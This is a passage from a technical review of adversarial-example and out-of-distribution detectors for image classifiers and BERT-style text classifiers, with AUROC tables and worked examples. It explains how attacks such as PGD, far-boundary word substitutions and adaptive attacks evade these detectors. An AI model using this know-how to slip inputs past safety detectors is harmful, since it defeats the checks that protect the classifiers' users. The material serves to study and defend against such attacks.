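Suppose a clean image has logits (6, 0) and the first class is correct. Its energy is −6.00. A DeepFool version might have logits (2.9, 3.1), with a softmax confidence of 0.55 and an energy of −3.70. A PGD version might have logits (−6, 12), with a confidence of almost 1 and an energy of −12.00. A detector that flags energies above −5 would catch the DeepFool image but accept the PGD one.

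Flagging unusually low energies as well would have worked well on ImageNet against PGD as Lorenz and colleagues ran it. The AUROC of 0.12% implies that a second threshold, set to flag the 5% of clean photographs with the lowest energies, would have caught at least 97% of the attacked ones. But in the example the energy has to pass −6.00, the clean image's value, as it falls from −3.70 to −12.00, so an attack of intermediate strength can leave it in the normal range.

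Nearest-neighbour distance has a related weakness, because it ignores the labels of the neighbours. If PGD moves a cat image's feature vector in among those of the training dog images, the distance is small and the detector accepts the image.

Mahalanobis distance reached 99.95% against PGD on ImageNet, but it was at chance against DeepFool and had done poorly on ordinary OOD images in the ImageNet benchmark. Lorenz and colleagues cite work that attributes its resistance to the covariance matrix. The experiment does not test this explanation, but it is plausible because PGD could well move the features in low-variance directions, which this distance weights more heavily.

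They conclude that detectors do well on either natural or adversarial shifts but rarely on both. None of the 16 detectors did well against all four attacks. Relative Mahalanobis distance came closest, with an AUROC of 95.23% against PGD on ImageNet and 65.11% against DeepFool.

### Distance methods designed to detect attacks

Well before the energy score appeared, researchers had built detectors that use training examples in a more elaborate way. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, searched for an input's nearest training neighbours in every layer of the network and checked their labels. The method adds up the neighbours whose label differs from a candidate label $j$:

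$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\text{layers}} \big(\text{number of neighbours with a label other than } j\big)$$

The method counts the neighbours whose labels differ from the network's prediction, then compares this total with the totals for a separate set of clean images. Suppose a network has three layers and the method finds five neighbours in each. For an ordinary photograph of a dog, 14 of the 15 neighbours might be dogs, which gives a total of 1. An image of a cat, altered so that the network labels it "dog", might have five cats as neighbours in the first layer, three cats and two dogs in the second, and five dogs in the third, which gives a total of 8. If only 2% of the clean images have a total of 8 or more, the label "dog" has very little support in the training data. A detector that measured distance in the third layer alone would miss the attack, because the five neighbours there are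 close.

The full Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues also uses several layers, and in each one it shifts the image slightly towards the nearest class average before measuring the distance. A logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns one weight per layer, combines the distances into a single score. For attack detection, this regression is trained on attacked and clean images, which gives it an advantage that the plain scores in the 2024 experiment lacked.

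Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, asked whether the training images nearest to an input are also the ones that support the network's answer. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test image would change if one training image $z$ counted slightly more during training:

$$I(z, x) = -\nabla L(x)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

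Here $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, and $H$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. A training image with a negative value is helpful, because giving it more weight would lower the loss on the test image. The most helpful training images tend to be close to a normal test image in feature space but far from an attacked one. The detector records the ranks and distances of the most helpful and most harmful training images and passes them to a logistic regression.

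Cohen and colleagues compared this detector with three others, including LID, which measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. They built their own attack detector from deep k-nearest neighbours, because Papernot and McDaniel had not formally defined one. The table gives AUROC in per cent for a ResNet-34 network.

| Images and attack | Deep k-NN | LID | Mahalanobis | Influence and neighbours |
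|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 95.82 | 95.80 | 97.49 | 99.32 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 86.83 | 93.24 | 94.74 | 98.31 |
| CIFAR-100, DeepFool | 76.71 | 51.61 | 62.05 | 77.17 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 73.78 | 73.71 | 78.53 | 96.60 |

These figures are far better than most of the plain scores' results, but each detector was trained on examples of the attack it was tested on. In a harder test, the logistic regressions were trained only on FGSM examples and used only the last layer's features. The influence detector's AUROC against PGD was then 93.94% on CIFAR-10 and 81.87% on CIFAR-100. Some of the drop may come from using one layer instead of all of them.

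Most of the detector's performance comes from one measurement, the distances to the most helpful training images. Against DeepFool on CIFAR-10, these distances alone gave an AUROC of 99.79%, compared with 99.82% for all the measurements together. The detector is slow, however. Looking up the nearest neighbours is relatively quick, but every new image also requires an influence calculation for each training image. To shorten their tests, Cohen and colleagues used a random 10,000 of the 49,000 training images.

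### Ten attacks in 2026

*TriScore*, the October 2026 paper that corrects energy for differences between classes, includes a newer test on familiar images altered by ten attacks on four ImageNet networks. Again, the attacks were not designed to fool the detector. The table gives the average AUROC over the ten attacks, in per cent. TriScore is the paper's own detector.

| Network | Softmax | Energy | Neighbours | TriScore |
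|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 59.64 | 54.60 | 57.96 | 62.11 |
| RegNet | 61.40 | 70.29 | 58.88 | 72.04 |
| ViT-B/16 | 58.43 | 59.57 | 54.96 | 63.11 |
| Swin-T | 59.99 | 59.40 | 59.24 | 65.91 |

Nearest-neighbour distance never beats both energy and softmax confidence, and energy clearly beats softmax confidence only on RegNet. None of these detectors would be much use in practice. With a threshold that catches 95% of attacked images, energy also flags 83% to 92% of clean photographs, depending on the network, and TriScore flags 71% to 89%.

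The results for ResNet-50 can be compared with those from 2024 because both studies built on the OpenOOD software and used the same perturbation limit of 4/255 for FGSM and PGD. The figures are AUROCs in per cent.

| Attack and year | Softmax | Energy | Neighbours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepFool, 2024 | 60.76 | 63.79 | 58.09 |
| DeepFool, 2026 | 60.97 | 60.95 | 55.26 |
| FGSM, 2024 | 70.45 | 74.42 | 68.43 |
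| FGSM, 2026 | 70.85 | 73.49 | 63.19 |
| PGD, 2024 | 4.08 | 0.12 | 55.74 |
| PGD, 2026 | 57.37 | 49.37 | 57.19 |

The studies roughly agree on DeepFool and FGSM, but energy's AUROC against PGD is 0.12% in one and 49.37% in the other. The number or size of PGD's steps may have differed, so that the 2024 attacks produced much more confident wrong answers. That would also explain why nearest-neighbour distance, which doesn't use the logits, hardly changed. The cause is unknown, so the reversal on ImageNet should be treated as the result of one particular attack set-up.

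TriScore combines its corrected energy with two other signals. The first estimates how far the features would have to move to erase the margin $\Delta$ between the largest logit and the average of the next four. It is $\Delta$ divided by the length of its gradient with respect to the features, so a margin of 3 and a gradient of length 6 give a distance of about 0.5. The second signal measures how much the class probabilities change when the detector mirrors or slightly crops the image. Against PGD on ResNet-50, this consistency check alone had an AUROC of 68.79%, better than the full combination's 61.61%. The check may work because the altered pixels fool the classifier only in their exact positions.

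The same paper tried combining three existing detectors: softmax confidence, nearest-neighbour distance and GEN, which measures how spread out the class probabilities are. The combination averaged 66.8% over the four networks, slightly above TriScore's 65.8%. Nearest-neighbour distance seems to add information that the output scores lack, even though it is weak alone.

### OOD images altered to look familiar

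The second threat is worse for the energy score because the attacker can target the score itself. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) used PGD to make OOD images look familiar and to make familiar images look OOD. The table gives AUROC in per cent for a CIFAR-10 classifier, averaged over several sets of OOD images.

| Altered images and limit on the change | Softmax | Energy |
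|---|---:|---:|
| OOD images, 2/255 | 57.81 | 55.20 |
| OOD images, 4/255 | 25.06 | 22.85 |
| OOD images, 8/255 | 3.76 | 3.24 |
| Familiar images, 2/255 | 68.44 | 72.34 |
| Familiar images, 4/255 | 48.73 | 51.22 |
| Familiar images, 8/255 | 27.89 | 20.79 |

In earlier tests without an attack, energy scores had an AUROC of around 90% on CIFAR-10. Pixel changes of at most 2/255, designed to make OOD images look in-distribution, reduce this to near chance. At 8/255, the altered OOD images almost always score as more in-distribution than real CIFAR-10 photographs. Stoica and colleagues did not test nearest-neighbour distance against these attacks, so their results don't show how well it resists them.

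They propose a remedy, ROSS, that can be added to any existing score. It makes 25 copies of an image with random noise, scores each one and takes the median. It also measures how widely the scores spread around that median, since they found that OOD images tend to have less stable scores. With scores oriented so that higher means more familiar, the result is

$$S = \min(\tau, m) + \max(0,\, m - \tau)\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\right)$$

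where $m$ is the median score, $\sigma$ is the spread and $\tau$ is a value that 95% of familiar images exceed. Only images above $\tau$ get a bonus for stability, because some very unfamiliar images have low scores that barely change under noise. Suppose $\tau = 5$, $m = 7$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, the value Stoica and colleagues use. An image with a spread of 0.1 scores 8, while one with a spread of 0.5 scores 7.2.

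ROSS raised energy's AUROC from 3.24% to 51.17% on OOD images altered by up to 8/255. Energy alone ranked nearly everything backwards, so this is a large improvement, but 51.17% is only about chance level. With changes of up to 4/255, the AUROC with ROSS was 69.96%. The attack in this comparison followed the gradient of the underlying score, not of ROSS as a whole, which favours ROSS.

An earlier method, PRO, likewise relies on the stability of scores. In *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), it replaces an image's score with the lowest score it can find among slightly altered copies:

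$$g^*(x) = \min_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} g(x + \delta)$$

A familiar image's score should fall less than an OOD image's, so the gap between them should widen. According to the paper, the new score will be no worse than the original. But Stoica and colleagues found that when an attacker altered OOD images by up to 4/255 on CIFAR-100, PRO lowered the AUROC of a detector based on distance to the decision boundary from 30.40% to 28.38%. PRO helps more when an attacker has altered familiar images to look OOD. In that test, it raised the same detector's AUROC from 32.94% to 38.82%.

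### Attackers who know about the detector

Most of the attacks on familiar images described above were not designed to evade the detector, so the results overstate how well detection would work against an attacker who can study the system's defences. Adaptive attackers, who try to evade the detector as well as fool the classifier, have defeated many detectors that did well against ordinary attacks.

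Cohen and colleagues tested their influence detector against an attack adapted to it. The detector's accuracy fell only from 91.95% to 90.81%, and they concluded that it was robust to attackers who know the method. The evidence for this is weak, because they tried only one such attack, built it themselves, and admit that it only approximates the ideal one.

*TriScore* reports that its own detector fails against attackers who target it. Images made to evade TriScore also often evaded softmax confidence and energy, although the attack targeted neither score.

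## Does the energy score expose adversarial text better than softmax confidence?

Softmax confidence detects most word-substitution attacks well, as long as the attack stops once the classifier's answer changes. There appears to be no published test of the energy score on these attacks, so it is unknown whether it does better. With two classes, the mathematics suggests that the difference is usually small.

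### Where adversarial text starts to look unusual

The best evidence on softmax confidence comes from Chiang and Lee, who compared clean, OOD and adversarial texts at each stage of a classifier's computation. They used BERT and RoBERTa classifiers fine-tuned on IMDB, SST-2 or AG-News. For each classifier, the OOD texts came from the other two datasets and Yelp reviews. The adversarial texts came from the collection of Yoo and colleagues and were generated with TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TF-adj. Each comparison used 500 texts of each kind where that many were available.

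Word counts alone didn't distinguish adversarial texts from clean ones. The attacks had replaced less than 25% of the words, so adversarial and clean texts were about equally similar to the training data in vocabulary.

Chiang and Lee then fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class's features in every layer, with a covariance matrix shared across classes, as in Mahalanobis distance. OOD texts were already distinguishable in the first layer. The second layer separated them best, with an AUROC of at least about 0.85 for every combination of datasets. Adversarial texts looked like clean ones until around the tenth of the twelve layers. This makes sense if early layers mostly represent the words themselves, which a near-synonym hardly changes, and later layers represent what the classifier needs to choose a label.

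Softmax confidence was erratic on OOD text. For example, a classifier trained on AG-News often assigned high confidence to SST-2 film reviews. But confidence was consistently lower on adversarial text than on clean text, and the table gives its AUROC for separating the two.

| Attack | BERT, IMDB | BERT, SST-2 | BERT, AG-News | RoBERTa, IMDB | RoBERTa, SST-2 | RoBERTa, AG-News |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
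| TextFooler | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| PWWS | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| BAE | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| TF-adj | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

Chiang and Lee warn that the TF-adj results are based on small samples. On SST-2, they had only 40 TF-adj texts for BERT and 30 for RoBERTa. But on IMDB they had 500 for BERT, and the AUROC was 0.82, compared with at least 0.97 for the other attacks.

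The choice of clean texts may explain this. Most of them are the originals of other texts that the same attack had successfully altered. TF-adj allows only very close substitutions, so it probably succeeds mostly on reviews that the classifier already classified with low confidence. The clean texts would then tend to have low confidence too.

The clean pool also leaves out texts that the classifier got wrong, since an attack counts as successful only if the classifier labelled the original text correctly. Misclassified texts tend to have low confidence and would cause false alarms in practice, so the AUROCs are probably somewhat too high.

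### A detector with two stages

Chiang and Lee combined their two findings into a detector that sorts texts into clean, OOD and adversarial. It first computes a text's Gaussian score from the second layer and labels the text OOD if the score is abnormal. If the score is normal, the detector checks the softmax confidence and labels the text adversarial if the confidence is low and clean if it is not. The Gaussian check has to come first because the confidence check would label a low-confidence OOD text as adversarial.

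The AUROCs in the table apply only if the first stage is perfect, so that no OOD text reaches the second. The first stage is nearly perfect for BERT classifiers trained on film reviews, with AUROCs of 0.96 or more. For those trained on AG-News, its AUROCs are only 0.86 to 0.93, so some OOD texts would get through.

Chiang and Lee also tested the two stages together. They set each threshold to misclassify 5% of clean development texts, so the full detector rejects up to about 10% of clean texts. They then measured how often it chose the correct label out of three, where guessing would give about 33% accuracy. With TextFooler attacks and Yelp reviews as the OOD text, accuracy was 83.1% for IMDB, 76.2% for SST-2 and 75.1% for AG-News. With BAE instead of TextFooler, it was 78.4%, 61.8% and 53.3%.

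Some of the highest accuracy figures are misleading. Accuracy reached 91.8% for SST-2 with TF-adj attacks and IMDB as the OOD text, but that test had only 40 adversarial texts alongside about 1,000 others. A detector that missed every attack would lose less than 4 percentage points of accuracy.

### Why an attack that stops early leaves low confidence

With two classes and a gap of $m$ between the logits, softmax confidence is

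$$\text{MSP} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-|m|}}$$

Let $m$ be the logit of the original answer minus the other logit. A word-substitution attack replaces words until $m$ turns negative. Suppose $m$ starts at 4 and three replacements bring it to 2.6, then 1.1, then −0.3. The attack stops there, and the classifier gives its wrong answer with a confidence of 0.57.

The final gap can't be larger than the change caused by the last replacement. In the example, that change was 1.4, so the confidence could not have exceeded 0.80. One word usually matters less in a long review than in a short one, so the attack should stop closer to the decision boundary in a long review. This may be why softmax confidence detects most attacks better on IMDB than on SST-2.

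In *DA³*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern with BERT-Attack. Most clean texts had a confidence above 0.9, while most attacked texts from MRPC, a collection of sentence pairs, were below 0.6.

The low confidence of adversarial texts is a side effect of attacks stopping early. Chiang and Lee point out that an adversarial text only has to make the classifier wrong, and a classifier can be wrong and very confident. In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) showed that detectors depend heavily on this side effect. They found that the attacks caught by a density-based detector from Yoo and colleagues had a small difference in probability between the two most likely classes, while the attacks it missed tended to have a large one. They concluded that such detectors recognise texts near the decision boundary, whether or not anyone has altered them.

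### What energy would add with two classes

The following argument is a derivation, not a measurement. Write $c$ for the average of the two logits, so that the logits are $c + m/2$ and $c - m/2$. At $T = 1$ the negative energy is

$$-E = \log\left(e^{c + m/2} + e^{c - m/2}\right) = c + \log\big(2\cosh(m/2)\big)$$

where $\cosh(a) = (e^a + e^{-a})/2$. The second term equals 0.69 when the logits tie and grows by about half a unit for each unit of gap. Like softmax confidence, it depends only on the size of the gap.

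Any difference between the two rankings therefore has to come from variation in $c$, which can help or mislead:

| Invented text | Logits | Softmax confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Clean | (6, 0) | 0.9975 | −6.00 |
| Attacked, low average logit | (0.2, −0.2) | 0.60 | −0.71 |
| Attacked, high average logit | (6, 5.6) | 0.60 | −6.51 |

Softmax confidence flags both attacked texts and does not distinguish between them. The energy score separates the first from the clean text very clearly, but it places the second further in-distribution than the clean text. Both results are possible under cross-entropy because it does not determine the overall level of the logits.

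If an ordinary attack shrinks the gap from 6 to 0.4 and leaves the average logit $c$ unchanged, the energy rises by 2.29. The average logit would have to rise considerably, by more than 2.29, for the attacked text to look more familiar than the clean text.

Random variation in $c$ can also make energy a worse detector. Suppose every clean text has a gap of 6 and every attacked text a gap of 0.4, so that softmax confidence separates them perfectly. If $c$ follows the same bell curve for clean and attacked text, with a standard deviation of 1, energy's AUROC is 0.95. With a standard deviation of 2, it is 0.79. Including $c$ helps energy detect attacks only if attacks tend to lower $c$. With a standard deviation of 1, an average drop of 1 would raise the AUROC from 0.95 to 0.99.

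Training gives some reason to expect little variation in $c$, which depends on the feature vector and on the sum of the output weights, $w_1 + w_2$. The random starting values of this sum are usually small, and plain gradient descent leaves the sum unchanged. Adam, which researchers commonly use to fine-tune BERT, also leaves it unchanged when there are two classes, because the gradients for $w_1$ and $w_2$ are exact opposites and Adam turns them into opposite updates.

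This doesn't guarantee a constant $c$, since the features change during fine-tuning, and even small changes in $c$ can reorder texts with similar gaps. On OOD text, the two scores nearly tied in Chen and colleagues' two-class tests, but energy did clearly worse in Jelenić and colleagues' test with ELECTRA. An ordinary attack makes the gap much smaller, so the two scores should usually agree on attacked texts.

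AG-News has four classes, so energy can differ more from softmax confidence. For example, two attacked news stories could have logits (1, 1, −1, −1) and (3, 3, −3, −3). Both have an average logit of 0 and a tie between the leading classes. Their confidences are similar, at 0.44 and 0.50, but their energies are −1.82 and −3.70. The second story would seem much less suspicious when judged by energy because two topics have high logits, even though the classifier can't choose between them.

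### The closest published tests

Several detectors use a classifier's logits on attacked text without computing energy. In their benchmark of nine attacks, Colombo and colleagues measured how close a text's logits lie to the centre of the training logits for the predicted class. This measure can flag logits that are unusually large as well as unusually small, whereas a larger top logit always makes a text look more familiar under the energy score.

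*That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (Mosca and Rando-Ramirez, 2022) presents a detector that perturbs the input text and looks for patterns in how the logits change. The detector compares several sets of logits, while the energy score summarises a single set. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares its own detector with three others designed for text, but not with the energy score.

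Other studies apply energy scores to text for purposes other than detecting adversarial text. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) reports that an energy-based detector still recognises machine-written text after attackers have altered it, but the detector does not flag the alteration itself. In *Trust The Typical* (2026), energy had AUROCs of only about 0.46 to 0.59 for detecting unsafe use of language models.

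Anyone who runs the missing test should check the energy formula. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) prints the energy as a sum of exponentials, without the minus sign and the logarithm, and then negates it to get a score that is meant to be higher for familiar inputs. This is probably a misprint, but using the formula as printed would reverse the ranking and turn an AUROC of 0.90 into 0.10.

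The closest measured comparison is Lorenz and colleagues' test on images altered by DeepFool, an attack that also stops near the decision boundary. Softmax confidence did slightly better than energy on CIFAR-10 and slightly worse on ImageNet. These results fit the expected small difference, but images and text differ too much for them to settle the question.

### Attacks that continue after the label flips

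An attacker can avoid the low confidence that might reveal an attack by continuing to replace words until the classifier is confident in its wrong answer. Yin and colleagues call the resulting texts far-boundary examples. They required the wrong answer to have a probability of at least 0.9 on SST-2, Yelp and AG-News, and at least 0.7 on SNLI, where the task is to decide how two sentences are related. They chose these thresholds so that attacked texts had about the same average confidence as clean ones.

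One example is a news item about Cisco investing in a Japanese research centre. The ordinary attack replaces "company" with "firm" and stops at a probability of 63%. The far-boundary version changes three other words and reaches 95%. One of these changes, from "years" to "decades", alters a fact but not the topic the classifier has to identify.

Far-boundary attacks are only slightly harder to carry out than the original attacks, and they preserve meaning almost as well. On SST-2, TextFooler fooled BERT on 95.1% of the texts with an average of 95 queries, and its far-boundary version succeeded on 94.8% with 108 queries. For three attacks, Yin and colleagues asked people to rate how well the changes preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating fell from 3.96 for the original versions to 3.90 for the far-boundary versions on SST-2, and from 4.11 to 4.08 on Yelp.

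They tested softmax confidence alongside two detectors that use feature vectors. RDE is the density-based detector of Yoo and colleagues. DIST, a baseline that Yin and colleagues devised themselves, averages the distances to the nearest training texts of each class, using 600 neighbours. Its score is

$$\text{DIST}(x) = d_{\hat y} - \min_{k \neq \hat y} d_k$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted class and $d_k$ the average distance to class $k$. Suppose the classifier calls a review negative, but its average distance is 5 to negative training reviews and 4 to positive ones. The score is 1, which is suspicious. If further substitutions change the distances to 3 and 6, the score falls to −3 and the review looks normal. Plain nearest-neighbour distance does not make this comparison between classes.

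The table gives the percentage of TextFooler attacks on BERT that each detector caught when it flagged 10% of clean texts.

| Dataset and attack | Softmax | RDE | DIST |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SST-2, ordinary | 64.0 | 62.9 | 64.0 |
| SST-2, far-boundary | 31.2 | 31.9 | 20.7 |
| Yelp, ordinary | 73.9 | 72.0 | 73.8 |
| Yelp, far-boundary | 66.0 | 31.5 | 54.8 |
| AG-News, ordinary | 95.2 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
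| AG-News, far-boundary | 82.0 | 71.9 | 66.6 |
| SNLI, ordinary | 56.7 | 46.3 | 37.2 |
| SNLI, far-boundary | 26.8 | 43.1 | 27.2 |

The loss can be much larger. For RoBERTa on AG-News, softmax confidence detected 93.5% of ordinary TextFooler attacks but only 30.5% of far-boundary ones. Its AUROC fell less, from 97.2% to 87.6%, so AUROC alone would have greatly understated the drop in detection. With BAE on SST-2, softmax confidence detected 12.8% of far-boundary attacks on BERT, barely more than the 10% that random flagging would catch. On Yelp, however, the far-boundary version of BAE was no harder for softmax confidence to detect than the ordinary one.

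Yin and colleagues overstate how badly existing detectors do on far-boundary examples when they call them "worse than random guess". They base this on F1 scores below 50%. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flagged texts that are attacks, and it equals 50% for a detector that flags a random half of all texts. But the tested detectors could flag only 10% of clean texts, and random flagging at that rate would give an F1 of about 17%. Softmax confidence scored 44.2% on the far-boundary SST-2 attacks. Its AUROC there was 81.9%, and none of the three detectors had an AUROC below 62% on any dataset or attack.

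Softmax confidence probably still helps detect these examples because they are not very far from the decision boundary. With two classes, a probability of 0.9 corresponds to a logit gap of 2.2, while a clean text with a probability of 0.9975 has a gap of 6. If attacks stop soon after reaching 0.9, many clean texts will still have higher confidence. Yin and colleagues did not report how detection changes as the required probability rises.

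The energy formula shows a similar weakening. If the gap starts at 6, an attack that ends at a gap of 0.4 goes unnoticed only if the average logit rises by more than 2.29. A rise of 1.80 is enough for an attack that ends at a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 for one that ends at 0.99.

If the attack restores the gap completely, softmax confidence would be at chance, but energy could still separate attacked from clean text through the average logit. If that average has a standard deviation of 1, energy's AUROC would be 0.76 if attacks lowered it by 1 and 0.24 if they raised it by 1. The formula doesn't determine which way attacks move the average logit, so only an experiment on attacked text could show whether energy helps.

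### Looking for unstable answers

Yin and colleagues propose a detector, also called ADDMU, that checks whether a confident answer survives small disturbances. It combines two measures of uncertainty.

The first, model uncertainty, leaves the text unchanged and disturbs the network by switching off a random 20% of the values in its hidden layers. The detector does this $N_m = 10$ times and computes the variance of the class probabilities. Data uncertainty leaves the network unchanged and hides random words of the text. For the classification of single texts, it uses $N_d = 100$ masked copies, hiding between 10% and 40% of the words, and measures how much probability the original answer $y$ loses:

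$$\text{MU} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{1}{N_m} \sum_{j=1}^{N_m} (p_{ij} - \bar p_i)^2, \qquad \text{DU} = \frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{j=1}^{N_d} \big(1 - p_y(x_j)\big)$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability of class $i$ in run $j$, $\bar p_i$ is its average over the runs, and $x_j$ is a masked copy of the text.

Suppose a classifier labels an attacked review "negative" with a probability of 0.95, but only because of two substituted words. Half of the masked copies hide at least one of these words, and in those copies the probability of "negative" drops to 0.2. In the other half it stays at 0.95. The data uncertainty is then (0.8 + 0.05)/2 = 0.425. A clean review with the same softmax confidence but several independent signs of a negative opinion might have a data uncertainty near 0.05.

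For each text, ADDMU finds the share of clean texts whose model uncertainty is at least as high, does the same for data uncertainty, and multiplies the two shares. If the shares are 4% and 10%, the product is 0.004. A smaller product is stronger evidence that the text is adversarial.

The table gives the percentage of TextFooler attacks on BERT caught at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Dataset and attack | Model uncertainty | Data uncertainty | ADDMU |
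|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SST-2, ordinary | 51.9 | 60.6 | 67.1 |
| SST-2, far-boundary | 54.4 | 55.4 | 62.0 |
| Yelp, ordinary | 71.7 | 76.3 | 78.7 |
| Yelp, far-boundary | 70.7 | 70.1 | 72.8 |
| AG-News, ordinary | 82.0 | 98.9 | 99.2 |
| AG-News, far-boundary | 90.7 | 97.2 | 97.5 |
| SNLI, ordinary | 65.1 | 59.6 | 68.9 |
| SNLI, far-boundary | 60.2 | 31.6 | 53.6 |

On ordinary attacks, ADDMU is only slightly better than softmax confidence on SST-2, Yelp and AG-News. Its main advantage is on far-boundary attacks, where it detects 62.0% on SST-2, compared with 31.2% for softmax confidence. Another table in the paper gives ADDMU's figure as 59.4%, which makes little difference to the comparison.

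Model uncertainty detects far-boundary attacks almost as well as ordinary ones, and on AG-News it detects them better. Data uncertainty fails on SNLI, perhaps because its texts average about eight words, so hiding one can remove information the task needs. ADDMU as a whole then does worse than model uncertainty alone. Yin and colleagues say that their detector keeps more than 90% of its performance under far-boundary attacks. This holds for AUROC, but the share of attacks it catches on SNLI falls from 68.9% to 53.6%.

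ADDMU runs the classifier more than 100 times for each text, while softmax confidence and energy need one run. Yin and colleagues also used about 100 attacked texts per dataset to choose its settings, whereas softmax confidence has no settings to choose. They did not test an attacker who keeps both uncertainties low. Far-boundary attacks are designed to restore confidence, so they mainly show how well detectors work when low confidence no longer signals an attack.

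### Attacks that change the meaning

Some of the attacked texts that detectors miss may not be adversarial. In one SST-2 example, BAE replaces "bright" with "bad", so that a film has "a bad sheen". The classifier's prediction changes from positive to negative, which is correct for the altered text.

Yin and colleagues asked people to label the sentiment of attacked reviews. For BAE attacks on SST-2, people judged that the sentiment had changed in 59.7% of those ADDMU missed and 13.6% of those it caught. For TextFooler on SST-2, the figures were 36.0% and 12.9%. ADDMU caught 45.9% of the BAE attacks, so the overall share for BAE was about 39% if the labelled samples were representative. Yin and colleagues write that more than half of the BAE examples had changed their true label, but this is true only of the missed ones.

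BAE on SST-2 also produced the lowest AUROC for softmax confidence in Chiang and Lee's experiments, at 0.75 for BERT. If an attack really makes a review negative, a classifier should be confident in that label, so the low AUROC is probably due in part to the attack. Energy would face the same problem, since a clearly negative review tends to produce one large logit whether or not an attacker altered it.

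## Do distances in feature space expose adversarial text?

Feature distances detect ordinary word-substitution attacks on long texts well, but it isn't clear that they do better than softmax confidence. They are weaker on short texts, and a threshold that catches most attacks also flags many clean texts. Most of the evidence concerns Mahalanobis-type distances. In the closest available test, nearest-neighbour distance did moderately well on film reviews and poorly on sentence pairs.

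### Where an attacked text ends up

Suppose the training texts at 0, 5 and 10 degrees on the earlier circle are positive reviews, and those at 90, 95 and 100 degrees are negative. The detector flags any text whose distance to the second-closest training text is above 0.3.

An attack moves a positive review, initially at 8 degrees, towards the negative cluster. The decision boundary is at 50 degrees. If the attack stops at 52 degrees, the two closest training texts are 38 and 42 degrees away, so the score is $2\sin(21°) = 0.72$ and the detector flags the review. If the attack continues to 93 degrees, the two closest training texts are 2 and 3 degrees away, and the score is 0.05, the same as for the clean review at 8 degrees. A genuine negative review could have exactly the same feature vector, so no detector that uses only this vector can tell the two apart.

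The decision boundary does not have to lie halfway between the clusters. If it lies at 18 degrees and the attack stops at 20, the two closest training texts are positive reviews 10 and 15 degrees away. The score is 0.26, and the detector accepts the review. But the classifier now labels the review negative, and the two closest negative training reviews are 70 and 75 degrees away. Using only negative reviews would give a score of 1.22. Many detectors for adversarial text therefore measure the distance only to training texts of the predicted class.

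### A robust Gaussian for each class

Yoo and colleagues' detector, robust density estimation (RDE), fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and flags a text whose features are improbable under the Gaussian of its predicted class. It needs training texts but no examples of attacks.

The detector first passes a sample of 8,000 training texts through the classifier and collects their feature vectors, each with 768 numbers. It then reduces each vector to 100 numbers. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) would do this by keeping the directions in which the features vary most. That removes the nearly constant directions that make a covariance matrix so hard to invert. RDE uses kernel PCA, which can also represent curved patterns. Apart from a centring step, each new feature is a weighted sum of similarities to the sampled training texts $z_i$:

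$$\tilde z_j = \sum_i a_{ij}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert z - z_i \rVert^2}$$

The weights $a_{ij}$ come from the training features, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. With $\gamma = 1$, a training text at distance 1 has a similarity of 0.37, and one at distance 3 has 0.0001. The new features therefore depend mostly on nearby training texts, and in this respect RDE resembles a nearest-neighbour method.

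The next step estimates an average and a covariance matrix for each class while ignoring outliers. The method, minimum covariance determinant, searches for the most compact subset of training texts, the one whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. With 4,000 texts in a class and 100 features, the default setting keeps about 51% of the texts.

A single outlier in the training data can make an unusual text look normal. Suppose five training texts have the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 on one feature. Their average is 6 and their variance is 50, so a new text at 8 has a squared Mahalanobis distance of only $(8-6)^2/50 = 0.08$. The four texts closest together have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, with an average of 2.5 and a variance of 1.25. Measured against these four, the new text's squared distance is 24.2.

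Finally, RDE computes the density of a new text under the Gaussian of its predicted class $\hat y$. Up to constants, a low density corresponds to a high value of

$$S(x) = (\tilde z - \mu_{\hat y})^\top \Sigma_{\hat y}^{-1} (\tilde z - \mu_{\hat y}) + \log \det \Sigma_{\hat y}$$

The first term is a squared Mahalanobis distance. The second adjusts for classes that are more spread out than others. The Mahalanobis score of Lee and colleagues instead uses one covariance matrix for all classes and takes the distance to the nearest class, whatever the classifier predicted.

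### Results on long and short texts

The benchmark contains successful attacks by TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TF-adj on four datasets. Yoo and colleagues compared RDE with a plain Gaussian fitted to the original 768 features and with two detectors that work on the words themselves. These are perplexity, which is higher when the language model GPT-2 assigns the text a lower probability, and frequency-guided word substitutions (FGWS).

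Attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones, so FGWS swaps rare words for more frequent synonyms and measures how much the classifier's confidence changes. In the invented review from earlier, it might change "wondrous" back to "wonderful", and the classifier's prediction would return to "positive". Unlike RDE, FGWS needs attacked texts to set its frequency threshold.

The table gives AUROC in per cent for TextFooler attacks on BERT.

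| Detector | IMDB | AG-News | Yelp | SST-2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
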